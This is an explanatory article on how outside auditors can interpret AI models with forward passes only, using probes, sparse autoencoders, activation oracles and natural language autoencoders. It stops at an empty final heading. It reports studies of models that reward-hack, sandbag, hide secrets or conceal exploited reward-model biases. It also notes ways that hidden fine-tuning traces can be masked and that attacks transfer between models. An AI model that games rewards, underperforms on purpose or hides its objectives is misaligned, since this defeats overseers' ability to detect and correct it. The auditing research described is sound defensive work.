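# What interpretability and auditing can achieve with forward passes only and no gradients

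## What is a forward-only audit, and what does the auditor go without?

In a forward-only audit, an outsider examines an AI model by running inputs through it and recording the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Some auditors may also overwrite a few of these numbers mid-run and observe the result. The auditor cannot run backpropagation, the reverse calculation that shows how the output would respond to a small change in each number. The model under audit is called the target model, to distinguish it from any model or tool the auditor owns. The restriction matters because much of interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, relies on backpropagation at some point, and because a developer can let outsiders run the model forward without letting them run backpropagation.

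### What a model computes in a forward pass

Most large language models are transformers, and a forward pass is one run of such a model from input to output. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). It then passes through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3, and the running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and only carries results between layers.

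A layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O ,$$

a weighted sum over the current and earlier positions. Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the two $W$ matrices are learned weights, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ come from comparing the vectors at the two positions. The second part of the layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It computes $g(xW_{in})W_{out}$, where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function, and the individual numbers that come out of $g$ are the neurons. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

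After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, the system picks the next token, and the process repeats with that token appended to the input.

An activation is a vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position. Each head and each MLP adds its output to the same stream, so the logits are a sum of separate contributions, apart from a rescaling step. A researcher can measure how much one head directly raised the score of "Paris" by taking the dot product of the head's output and the "Paris" column of $W_U$. This method is called direct logit attribution, and it takes a single forward pass. It misses any effect the head had by changing the input to later layers.

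### What the backward pass adds

Before a backward pass, the experimenter chooses a metric, a single output number that is often the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. The pass then works backward from the metric layer by layer, using the chain rule to calculate, for each activation and weight in the model, how fast the metric would change if that value changed slightly. These rates make up the gradient.

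A made-up example shows why this is so useful. Take a model with 50 layers of 40 heads each and a prompt of 100 tokens, and ask which head matters at which position. The direct experiment is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces one activation with its value from another input and measures the change in the metric. Each replacement typically needs its own forward pass, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out, so the full survey takes 200,000 of them. Attribution patching estimates all 200,000 effects together. For an activation $a$, a replacement $\tilde a$ and a metric $m$, the estimate is

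$$(\tilde a - a)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

the proposed change multiplied by the rate. Ferrando and colleagues put the price at two forward passes and one backward pass, even when the researcher wants a score for every connection between components. The estimate treats the model as a straight line around the current input, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that this is sometimes a poor approximation.

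Gradients also show which way to change an input, a vector or a weight to raise the metric, so a program can search by taking a small step, recomputing the gradient and stepping again. Training works like this, and so do many algorithms for attacking models.

An auditor who can change activations could in principle recover any of these rates without a backward pass, by changing one number slightly, running the model again, and dividing the change in the metric by the size of the nudge. But this takes a separate run for each number, and there are too many numbers for that to be practical.

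### The steps of access

The lowest level of access is text output, where the auditor writes prompts and reads replies. This is enough to prove that a failure exists, since a single transcript can show it.

Logits let an auditor measure rare behaviour. A next token with a probability of one in 10,000 turns up about once in 10,000 samples, but the auditor can read its probability from the logits after one pass. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses logits to infer the purpose of a model's fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. It compares the fine-tuned model's next-token scores with those of its base model. The method also works with the log-probabilities that some commercial interfaces return, but it works less well when the interface returns only the top five tokens and the two models' lists barely overlap.

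Read access is permission to record activations. It lets the auditor test whether the model represents some piece of information, regardless of what its replies show. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With prompts alone, the auditor has only replies to inspect, but read access also lets them train a classifier on the activations to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If no classifier could do this, that would be stronger evidence than the replies that this sort of pandering does not occur. The failure of a single classifier is weaker evidence, because another might succeed.

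Write access is permission to change activations during a forward pass and observe the result. It lets an auditor test whether activations cause a behavior, rather than only correlate with it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 and the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three neurons in one layer to the value 10 reverses the meaning of the output, with "lie" in place of "truth". Recording those neurons without changing them could have shown only that they tend to be active when such words appear.

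The next level of access is gradients, which add the ability to survey all components at once. The highest level is weights and fine-tuning. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do everything the lower levels allow, unobserved. Fine-tuning lets the auditor check whether a capability that safety training seemed to remove comes back after a little more training.

This order is convenient, but it is no strict ladder. OpenAI has sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 to customers who never saw an activation.

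### Why "grey-box" and "white-box" do not settle the matter

Writing on AI audits usually describes access with three labels from software testing. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs, white-box access covers the full system, and grey-box access falls somewhere in between. Casper and colleagues added "outside-the-box" access for contextual material such as documentation, source code and training data. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) both build on these definitions. The two papers classify the same permissions differently, even though they share two authors, one of them Casper.

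| What the auditor gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) | not placed | black-box | grey-box |
| Token probabilities | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box |
| Recorded activations | grey-box | grey-box | "some" in grey-box, all in white-box |
| Changes to activations | not placed | white-box | not placed |
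| Gradients | white-box | white-box | not placed |
| Fine-tuning on the auditor's data | white-box | grey-box | outside-the-box |
| Fine-tuning with the auditor's own loss function | white-box | white-box | outside-the-box |

A loss function is the number that training tries to lower, so choosing it means choosing what the training is for.

An auditor who can record every activation but has no weights and runs no backward passes has grey-box access, as Charnock and colleagues define it. If the auditor may also change activations, their scheme classes the access as white-box and lists it in the same entry as gradients. Brundage and colleagues define grey-box access as covering only some activation patterns and white-box access as including the weights, so the auditor falls between the two. Gradients appear elsewhere in their paper, in a longer list of access types, grouped with activations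 and attention patterns as "model internals." The second of their four assurance levels requires grey-box access, and auditors at that level are expected to use model internals to investigate sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on tests. It is unclear whether those internals must include gradients, so a developer could agree to that level and refuse every backward pass, and both sides could claim to be following the text.

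In the older paper, Casper and colleagues say grey-box access can include neuron activations, yet their summary of techniques marks interpretability of internal mechanisms as impossible with grey-box access. They explain that grey-box access varies in degree and that the summary uses token probabilities as the common example. A reader who consults only the summary would conclude that a forward-only auditor can do no interpretability.

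Other fields define grey-box and black-box access differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, grey-box access means logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but no model internals. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) calls access to output probabilities black-box and access to raw logits grey-box. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the probabilities determine the logits except for that constant, which is the only extra information this kind of grey-box access gives.

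It is safer and more informative to state whether the auditor can record activations, change them, run a backward pass, and fine-tune the model than to use any of the labels.

### Whose gradient?

The auditor cannot run backward passes through the target model but can run them through tools they build themselves, so a good deal of interpretability is still possible.

A probe is a small classifier trained on recorded activations to detect a property. Suppose the auditor records an activation $a$ for each of several thousand statements and gives each statement a label $z$, true or false. Training adjusts the probe's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(p_\theta(a), z)$. The recorded activations stay fixed during training, so the gradient $\partial L/\partial\theta$ depends only on the probe, the activations and the labels. The auditor could therefore train the probe with the target model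 switched off.

The same holds for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few features in a large dictionary. Its usual loss compares the reconstructed activation with the recorded one. SAEs take far more compute than probes, and Sharkey and colleagues note that an SAE typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. But the auditor can train one on their own computers without further permission.

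Distributed alignment search looks similar and falls on the other side of the line. It seeks a small subspace of an activation that carries one concept. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, the method takes the activations $h$ and $h'$ from two inputs and builds

$$\tilde h = h - hU^{\mathsf T}U + h'U^{\mathsf T}U ,$$

which swaps only the part that lies inside the subspace $U$. It then puts $\tilde h$ back into the model and adjusts $U$ by gradient descent until the output changes in the intended way. By the chain rule,

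$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial U} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial \tilde h}\,\frac{\partial \tilde h}{\partial U}.$$

The auditor can compute the second factor on their own, but the first requires a backward pass through every layer of the target above the swap. A forward-only auditor therefore cannot train $U$ in this way, even though $U$ is small and belongs to the auditor. With write access, an auditor who already has a candidate $U$ can still test it.

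Training the auditor's parameters needs the forbidden gradient if those parameters affect the target's computation and the training objective depends on the result. An SAE trained to preserve the target's final output, rather than to reconstruct the recorded activation, would therefore need that gradient.

The tuned lens, a trained linear map that converts a middle-layer activation into a prediction of the next token, is a borderline case. Its training gradient passes through the unembedding matrix $W_U$ but skips the layers in between, so a copy of that matrix is enough to compute it. The developer might supply the matrix. If not, an auditor who records full logits and the vectors that enter the unembedding can solve for $W_U$ by linear algebra, given enough prompts.

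The auditor may also run backward passes through a model other than the one being audited. Casper and colleagues report that attackers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running gradient-based search on an open-source model, then trying the results on the closed ones.

### When the developer runs the backward pass

In an intermediate arrangement, the developer computes gradients and returns only a result, so the auditor can learn from them without receiving the gradients themselves. With a fine-tuning interface, for example, the auditor uploads training examples, the developer's servers run the backward passes and update the weights, and the auditor queries the altered model.

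Casper and colleagues call the general version "de facto white-box" access. Auditors can run arbitrary procedures on a model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. They also describe a proposal to have auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, after which the developer runs the tests on the real model and data.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a working service built by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, comes close to this. It hosts large open-weight models. A researcher writes an experiment in ordinary code, which the software converts into a graph of operations. The server runs that graph interleaved with the model's own computation and returns the values the researcher marked for saving. Experiments can record and change activations, compute gradients and run training loops without the user storing the weights. NDIF gives more access than a fine-tuning interface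 because users can save the gradient itself. It also shows that a developer can withhold weights and still provide gradients.

An audit that uses developer-run gradients is not strictly forward-only. If the developer runs attribution patching and provides a ranking of the most important components, the auditor has to trust that the developer used the right model and the right metric. An auditor with write access can partly check the ranking by patching the top few components directly and comparing the measured effects with the estimates. This check would miss components wrongly ranked near the bottom.

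The table lists the minimum access each main method needs. For methods that use gradients, the last column shows where the backward pass runs.

| Method | What the auditor does | Least access to the target | Backward pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets and manual prompting | Sends inputs and judges the replies | Text outputs | none |
| Transferred attack | Finds an attack on another model and tries it on the target | Text outputs | the auditor's model |
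| Comparison of next-token scores | Compares a fine-tuned model with its base model | Logits or top log-probabilities of both | none |
| Probe | Trains a classifier on recorded activations | Read access | the probe |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrites activations as a few active features | Read access | the autoencoder |
| Activation oracle | Trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations | Read access | the oracle |
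| Direct logit attribution | Multiplies a component's output by the unembedding | Read access and the unembedding matrix | none |
| Activation patching | Replaces an activation and measures the metric | Write access | none |
| Steering with a ready-made vector | Adds a direction to activations to change behaviour | Write access | none |
| Attribution patching | Estimates the effect of every patch at once | Gradients | the target |
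| Distributed alignment search | Learns the subspace that carries a concept | Gradients | the target |
| Gradient-guided prompt search | Uses gradients to choose changes to the input | Gradients | the target |
| Fine-tuning on custom data | Trains the target further and tests it again | Fine-tuning interface | the target, run by the developer |
| Unrestricted study of the parameters | Copies, inspects and edits the weights | Weights | the target, if wanted |

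## What can be learned by reading activations alone?

An auditor can often tell from recorded activations what sort of input a model was processing, which next words its middle layers already favoured, and what subject its developer recently fine-tuned it on. But the auditor can rarely tell from these alone whether the model used the information they found.

### Averages and probes

The simplest method involves no training at all. The auditor collects inputs that have some property and inputs that lack it, runs both sets through the target model, and records an activation for each input at one layer. The difference between the two class averages,

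$$\theta = \mu_+ - \mu_- ,$$

is a direction that points from one class toward the other. The dot product $\theta\cdot a$ scores any new activation $a$, and the auditor picks a threshold above which a score counts as a detection. A common refinement scores with $\theta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}a$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so that directions in which activations vary widely anyway get less weight. The auditor needs labelled inputs and read access to one layer, and computes no gradient.

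A linear probe also scores activations along a direction, but it learns the direction from the labels:

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot a + b).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is large when $p$ is far from the true label $z$. For one example, the gradient with respect to $w$ is $(p - z)\,a$, and the auditor already has all three quantities. The auditor must also decide how to combine the activations at an input's token positions. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tried the average, the maximum, the last token and a weighted sum.

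Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied whether Llama 3.3 70B distinguishes tests from real use. Asking the model is awkward, because the question itself suggests a test. Their most useful direction came from questions about whether the model was being evaluated, each paired with a "yes" and a "no" answer. They recorded activations at the answer and, at each of the 80 layers, took the difference between the mean activations for the two answers. They repeated this with five other training sets, which gave 480 directions in total. The experiments took about 40 GPU hours.

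The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The chosen direction reached 0.816 on prompts from testing and deployment, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.682 for a direction built from bare yes and no answers. The 0.816 is probably somewhat too high, since they used the same prompts to choose the layer. They then applied the direction to four sets of prompts from deception evaluations. It marked as test-like all of the insider-trading prompts, 94% of those on deliberate underperformance, 81% of the role-playing ones and 37% of a set called AI Liar.

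Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies the difference of means to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks of multi-step tasks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. The researchers computed the direction from simple synthetic code examples, then looked for internet text that scored high on it to find out what it represented. One passage described manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-translation model that cheated by hiding information in faint noise.

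Neither passage resembles the training examples, which is good evidence that the direction tracks something like gaming a measure rather than a quirk of code. Goodfire also reports that its probes catch cases that language models monitoring the chain of thought miss, and that they generalize well beyond their training data. The word "know" in the title is stronger than this evidence supports, because a signal can accompany cheating without playing any part in it.

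### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

With the logit lens, the auditor treats a middle-layer activation as if it had come from the last layer and converts it straight into next-token probabilities:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(N(a)\,W_U\big).$$

$N$ is the model's final normalization step, a rescaling, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The method needs no labels, training or gradients, but it does need $W_U$ and the parameters of $N$, which a developer may not include with recorded activations. The developer could also run this step and return the top tokens.

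Middle layers may not store information in the format that the unembedding expects, which limits the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the model Minerva-7B, compares the logit lens with a version that corrects for the later layers using their Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which later activations change with earlier ones. The correction was critical for reading information out, but it requires derivatives through the target model. An auditor limited to forward passes therefore has to use the plain lens, use the tuned lens, or train a probe.

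A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels either. In its basic form it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(aW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = fW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $f$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat a$ is the reconstruction of the activation. Training lowers

$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

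The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes heavy use of features, and $\lambda$ balances the two. In practice, training also limits the length of the decoder's rows, because otherwise shrinking $f$ and enlarging $W_{\text{dec}}$ would lower the penalty without reducing the use of features. As with a probe, training requires gradients only through the auditor's own network. One SAE that Tyagi and Heimersheim used, for a layer of Gemma 2 9B, has 16,384 features, of which about 408 are active at a time.

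To interpret a feature, a researcher collects the passages that activate it most and labels what they share, or has a language model do so. An auditor can then list the features active during a suspicious reply, which can reveal a property nobody thought to test for. A probe cannot do this. The extra work often gains little when the auditor already knows which property to look for. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines.

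SAEs also need far more data than probes. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 numbers per token at each layer, so recording one layer over a billion tokens, a normal amount for SAE training, would produce about seven terabytes at two bytes per number. A developer willing to return activations for a few thousand prompts may refuse to return that much. Public SAEs exist for some open models, but an auditor of a closed model has to train one or get the developer's.

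### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the auditor can record activations from both the fine-tuned model and the version it started from, subtraction can show what changed. For token position $j$, averaged over $n$ texts $x_i$, the difference is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - a_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\right).$$

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They computed the difference in middle-layer activations between each fine-tuned model and its original, using the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. The texts were unrelated to these purposes, but the differences still reflected them. For the baking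 model, the differences yielded tokens such as "Culinary".

The researchers tested how informative the differences were by giving them to an investigator agent, a language model that audits another model on its own. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models when it could prompt the two models five times, and for 82% when it could not prompt them at all. The best agent without the differences identified the purpose for 39%, even though it could prompt the models 50 times.

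These figures overstate what read access alone can do. Besides logit-lens results, the agent received text the model generated with the difference added to its activations, and the output of Patchscope, which inserts the difference into another prompt and records the next-token prediction. The last two techniques require write access, and Patchscope gave better results than the logit lens.

The models were also unusually easy to audit. Each model's training examples all shared a subject, and Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted by adding a constant bias toward it. In three small models trained on false facts, mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training examples substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5, where 2 meant identifying the general topic. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot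 left few or no traces. A developer could therefore hide a fine-tuning objective fairly easily by mixing in unrelated text, although in some models this also weakened the training's intended effect.

### Decodable information may go unused

A probe succeeds if a property leaves a linear trace in the activations, even if later layers don't use that trace. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the trace could be left over from earlier processing.

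Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can detect information a model doesn't need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then probed the models for tense on other sentences. For one architecture, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Chance was 50%. Much of the tense information came from word vectors already trained on other text, since accuracy fell to about 61% when the models started from random vectors. These were small models of an older design, but the finding may still be relevant to modern language models, which also learn from a great deal of text unrelated to the behaviour under audit.

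The Minerva study found a similar gap. A linear probe distinguished true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77. But removing the probe's direction from the activations restored the true answer on none of the 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it, while removing a direction associated with the false answer restored the true answer on 11.

The Minerva result shows that the probe's direction was a poor way to influence the behaviour, but the model may still have used the same information in another form. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that removing one probe direction does not remove the information, because a new probe can find it elsewhere in the activations. When the researchers erased the whole subspace that linear probes could read, they found that the models did depend on the information.

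In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) broke a true-or-false probe into SAE features and found that the features best aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's answers. Their full method ranks features partly by gradient, which a forward-only auditor cannot compute. But combining the probe with statistics on how active each feature was also recovered substantially more of the features that mattered than alignment alone. Those statistics need only read access, though confirming that a feature mattered still required changing it.

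A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model fails to express in its answers. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reworded prompts that ask a model to tell deployment from evaluation. The accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's answers fell from 0.575 to 0.338, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. Across up to 37 models, how well a probe could detect the distinction did not predict how well the model could state it. The information can still affect behaviour, since pushing activations along a direction for this distinction at three layers changed the behaviour of one 8-billion-parameter model. An auditor who can only read activations cannot tell whether a model uses the information a probe detects.

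A probe can also detect the situation a model is in rather than what the model is about to do. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reports negative results for three methods meant to flag harmful text or tool use before a model produces it. An auditor who takes a high probe score as evidence that a model is planning something could be mistaken, because a stressful scenario may raise the score whatever the model does next.

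If a linear probe fails to detect a property, that shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear probes in several languages. But a sufficiently powerful probe can compute almost any property of the input on its own, so its success reveals little about the model.

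### Checks that need no gradients

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of the work a probe does by itself. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. They define

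$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer labelled parts of speech almost equally well, with accuracies of 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random labels, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. An auditor can run this check on activations already recorded. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a version of it with nonlinear probes and found that, without it, the researchers would have wrongly declared an object-colour task decodable in all six models they tested.

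Control tasks do not detect a probe that has learned the wrong property. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in a common way, using benchmark questions as examples of evaluation and real users' prompts as examples of deployment. A language model then rewrote user prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe had learned to recognize the format of benchmarks, so it classified 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as evaluation and none of a set of conversational test prompts.

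Training on both formats in both classes cut the first error to 7.2% and raised correct detection of the conversational tests to 100%. This is not conclusive, because the conversational tests used for training and testing all came from one dataset, and the new probe may partly have learned to recognize that dataset. The result also bears on the work of Nguyen and colleagues, whose best direction came from yes-or-no pairs rather than benchmarks. This avoids the most obvious confusion, but they noticed that prompts that scored as test-like often had more structured formatting, and that real users' maths questions tended to score as test-like.

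An auditor can also check a probe by training a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the activations have added nothing that the auditor could not get from the transcript. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. On models trained to underperform deliberately without mentioning it, which is the kind of underperformance an auditor cares most about, the probe scored 0.51, close to guessing, against 0.89 in the unfiltered test.

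In an Alignment Forum post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues present nine tasks in analysing a model's written reasoning. Probes and a classifier based on word frequencies both often beat a prompted language model on data unlike the training set. Beating a language-model monitor is therefore a weak argument for using activations unless the probe also beats the word-frequency classifier. More broadly, *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the results of direct comparisons between probes and text-only monitors as mixed.

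All three checks help establish what a probe detects. None shows that the model uses it.

### How many labels, and from where?

Some probes need relatively few training examples. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B with 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. For probes that detected high-stakes situations or replies that could harm someone, 80 conversations brought the AUROC within a few hundredths of its value at 590. For probes that detected whether a reply followed the user's instructions, the AUROC was up to 0.21 lower with 80 conversations than with 590.

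The difference came from how varied the concept was. For any one kind of conversation, a probe typically made half its total improvement within 7 to 11 examples of that kind. But a model can fail to follow instructions in many ways, including refusing without reason and contradicting a supplied document, and examples of one helped the probe less with the others. An auditor should therefore list the forms a behaviour can take and collect some examples of each.

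The small numbers depended on additional labelled data. Checkervarty decided when to stop training by testing each probe on a separate labelled set of 290 to 1,908 real conversations, which an auditor may not have. Synthetic data also made probes look more general than they were. A probe trained on one kind of instruction failure scored 0.80 on other kinds when all the examples were synthetic, and 0.59 when all were real.

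Labels for deception are often uncertain. Models seldom deceive on request in their normal role, so researchers set up artificial examples. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that these often fail to show strategic deception, meaning an attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex, and one told to play a dishonest character may be following instructions. A prompt full of false information may change what the model treats as true, so that its false answer is in a sense honest. A probe trained on these cases could score well by detecting role-play. It might still work on real deception, but the researchers say that testing this would require real examples labelled with confidence, which the field lacks.

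Tyagi and Heimersheim tested ways to improve probes when an auditor has only a few real cases. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or all available negatives (1,750 for spam detection and 340 for honesty). Using all the negatives raised the best probes' AUROC by about 0.05 on average. Having a language model write a few more positives helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but performance fell when it wrote ten or twenty times as many, apparently because the probes learned that model's writing style. However, spam is an easy concept, and the honesty examples came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models into false answers. Smith and colleagues use MASK to illustrate the role-play problem, so the method remains untested on deception that isn't staged.

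## Can activations be turned into readable text?

A probe tests for one property, which the auditor has to choose in advance. Several newer methods train a language model to turn activations into ordinary text, either by answering an auditor's questions about them or by describing them unprompted. The text is often right about the general subject but wrong about the details. Researchers disagree about how much it reveals beyond what a careful reader could work out from the input.

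### Asking questions about an activation

The models that answer questions are called activation oracles. To use one that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built, the auditor runs the target model on some text and records activations $v_1, \dots, v_K$ at one layer. The auditor then writes a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, $K$ placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive in tone. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder:

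$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

Rescaling gives the injected vector the same norm as the vector it is added to, so activations from different layers are injected at a consistent size. The oracle then generates its answer as any language model would.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the system prompt (the standing instructions) that the target had received, and others were yes-or-no questions made from seven labelled datasets. In the rest, the oracle received up to 20 activations and had to predict the tokens that came just before or after, which requires no labels. As with a probe, the backward pass runs only through the auditor's tool. Training took 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

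The researchers tested the oracles on four auditing tasks, using models fine-tuned to hide something or to behave badly in one narrow area. The activations used to train the oracles all came from the original models.

- In Taboo, each of 20 models gives hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.
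- In the secret side constraint task, a model follows an instruction that arrives in an encoded form and never reveals it. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.
- In the user gender task, a model acts on an assumption about its user's gender and denies having one. The oracle again beat the earlier interpretability methods.
- In the last task, six models had learned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between each model's activations and those of its original. An investigator agent that relied on its answers averaged about 2 out of 5, which meant identifying the subject of the fine-tuning. The agent did as well with the activation-difference method of Minder and colleagues, which needs tuning for each model.

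On the three secret-keeping tasks, the best method that used no activations was to have the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat this method on only two of the three tasks. They also often give wrong answers without expressing doubt, because their training didn't teach them to express it.

### Describing an activation without a question

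Oracles need training questions with known answers, and an auditor has to know what to ask. Natural language autoencoders avoid both requirements. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbalizer takes an activation $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training lowers the average of

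$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The idea is that a description from which another model can rebuild the activation must contain much of the same information.

Training the reconstructor and the verbalizer requires no backward pass through the target model. The reconstructor learns to predict activations from descriptions by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is sampled text, and gradients can't pass back through the sampling. It writes several descriptions of the same activation $h$, each description $z$ receives a reward of $-\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$, and training makes the higher-reward descriptions more likely.

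This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first fine-tune both modules on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and then penalize the verbalizer for drifting from that style. After fine-tuning, the reconstructions account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raises this to 60% to 80%.

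The process takes a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU hours. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Anthropic's researchers found the descriptions most useful for suggesting hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model wrote anything in that language. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies had been left in the original language. It is hard to think of a question to an oracle that would have produced the same lead.

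Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned, so the right answer was known. The model's training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An investigator agent then had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour without access to the model's training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and under 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

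That is a large relative improvement, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. The autoencoder helped the agent connect a behaviour to its motive, but it did not significantly increase the number of behaviours the agent found. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

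### Writing text that reproduces an activation

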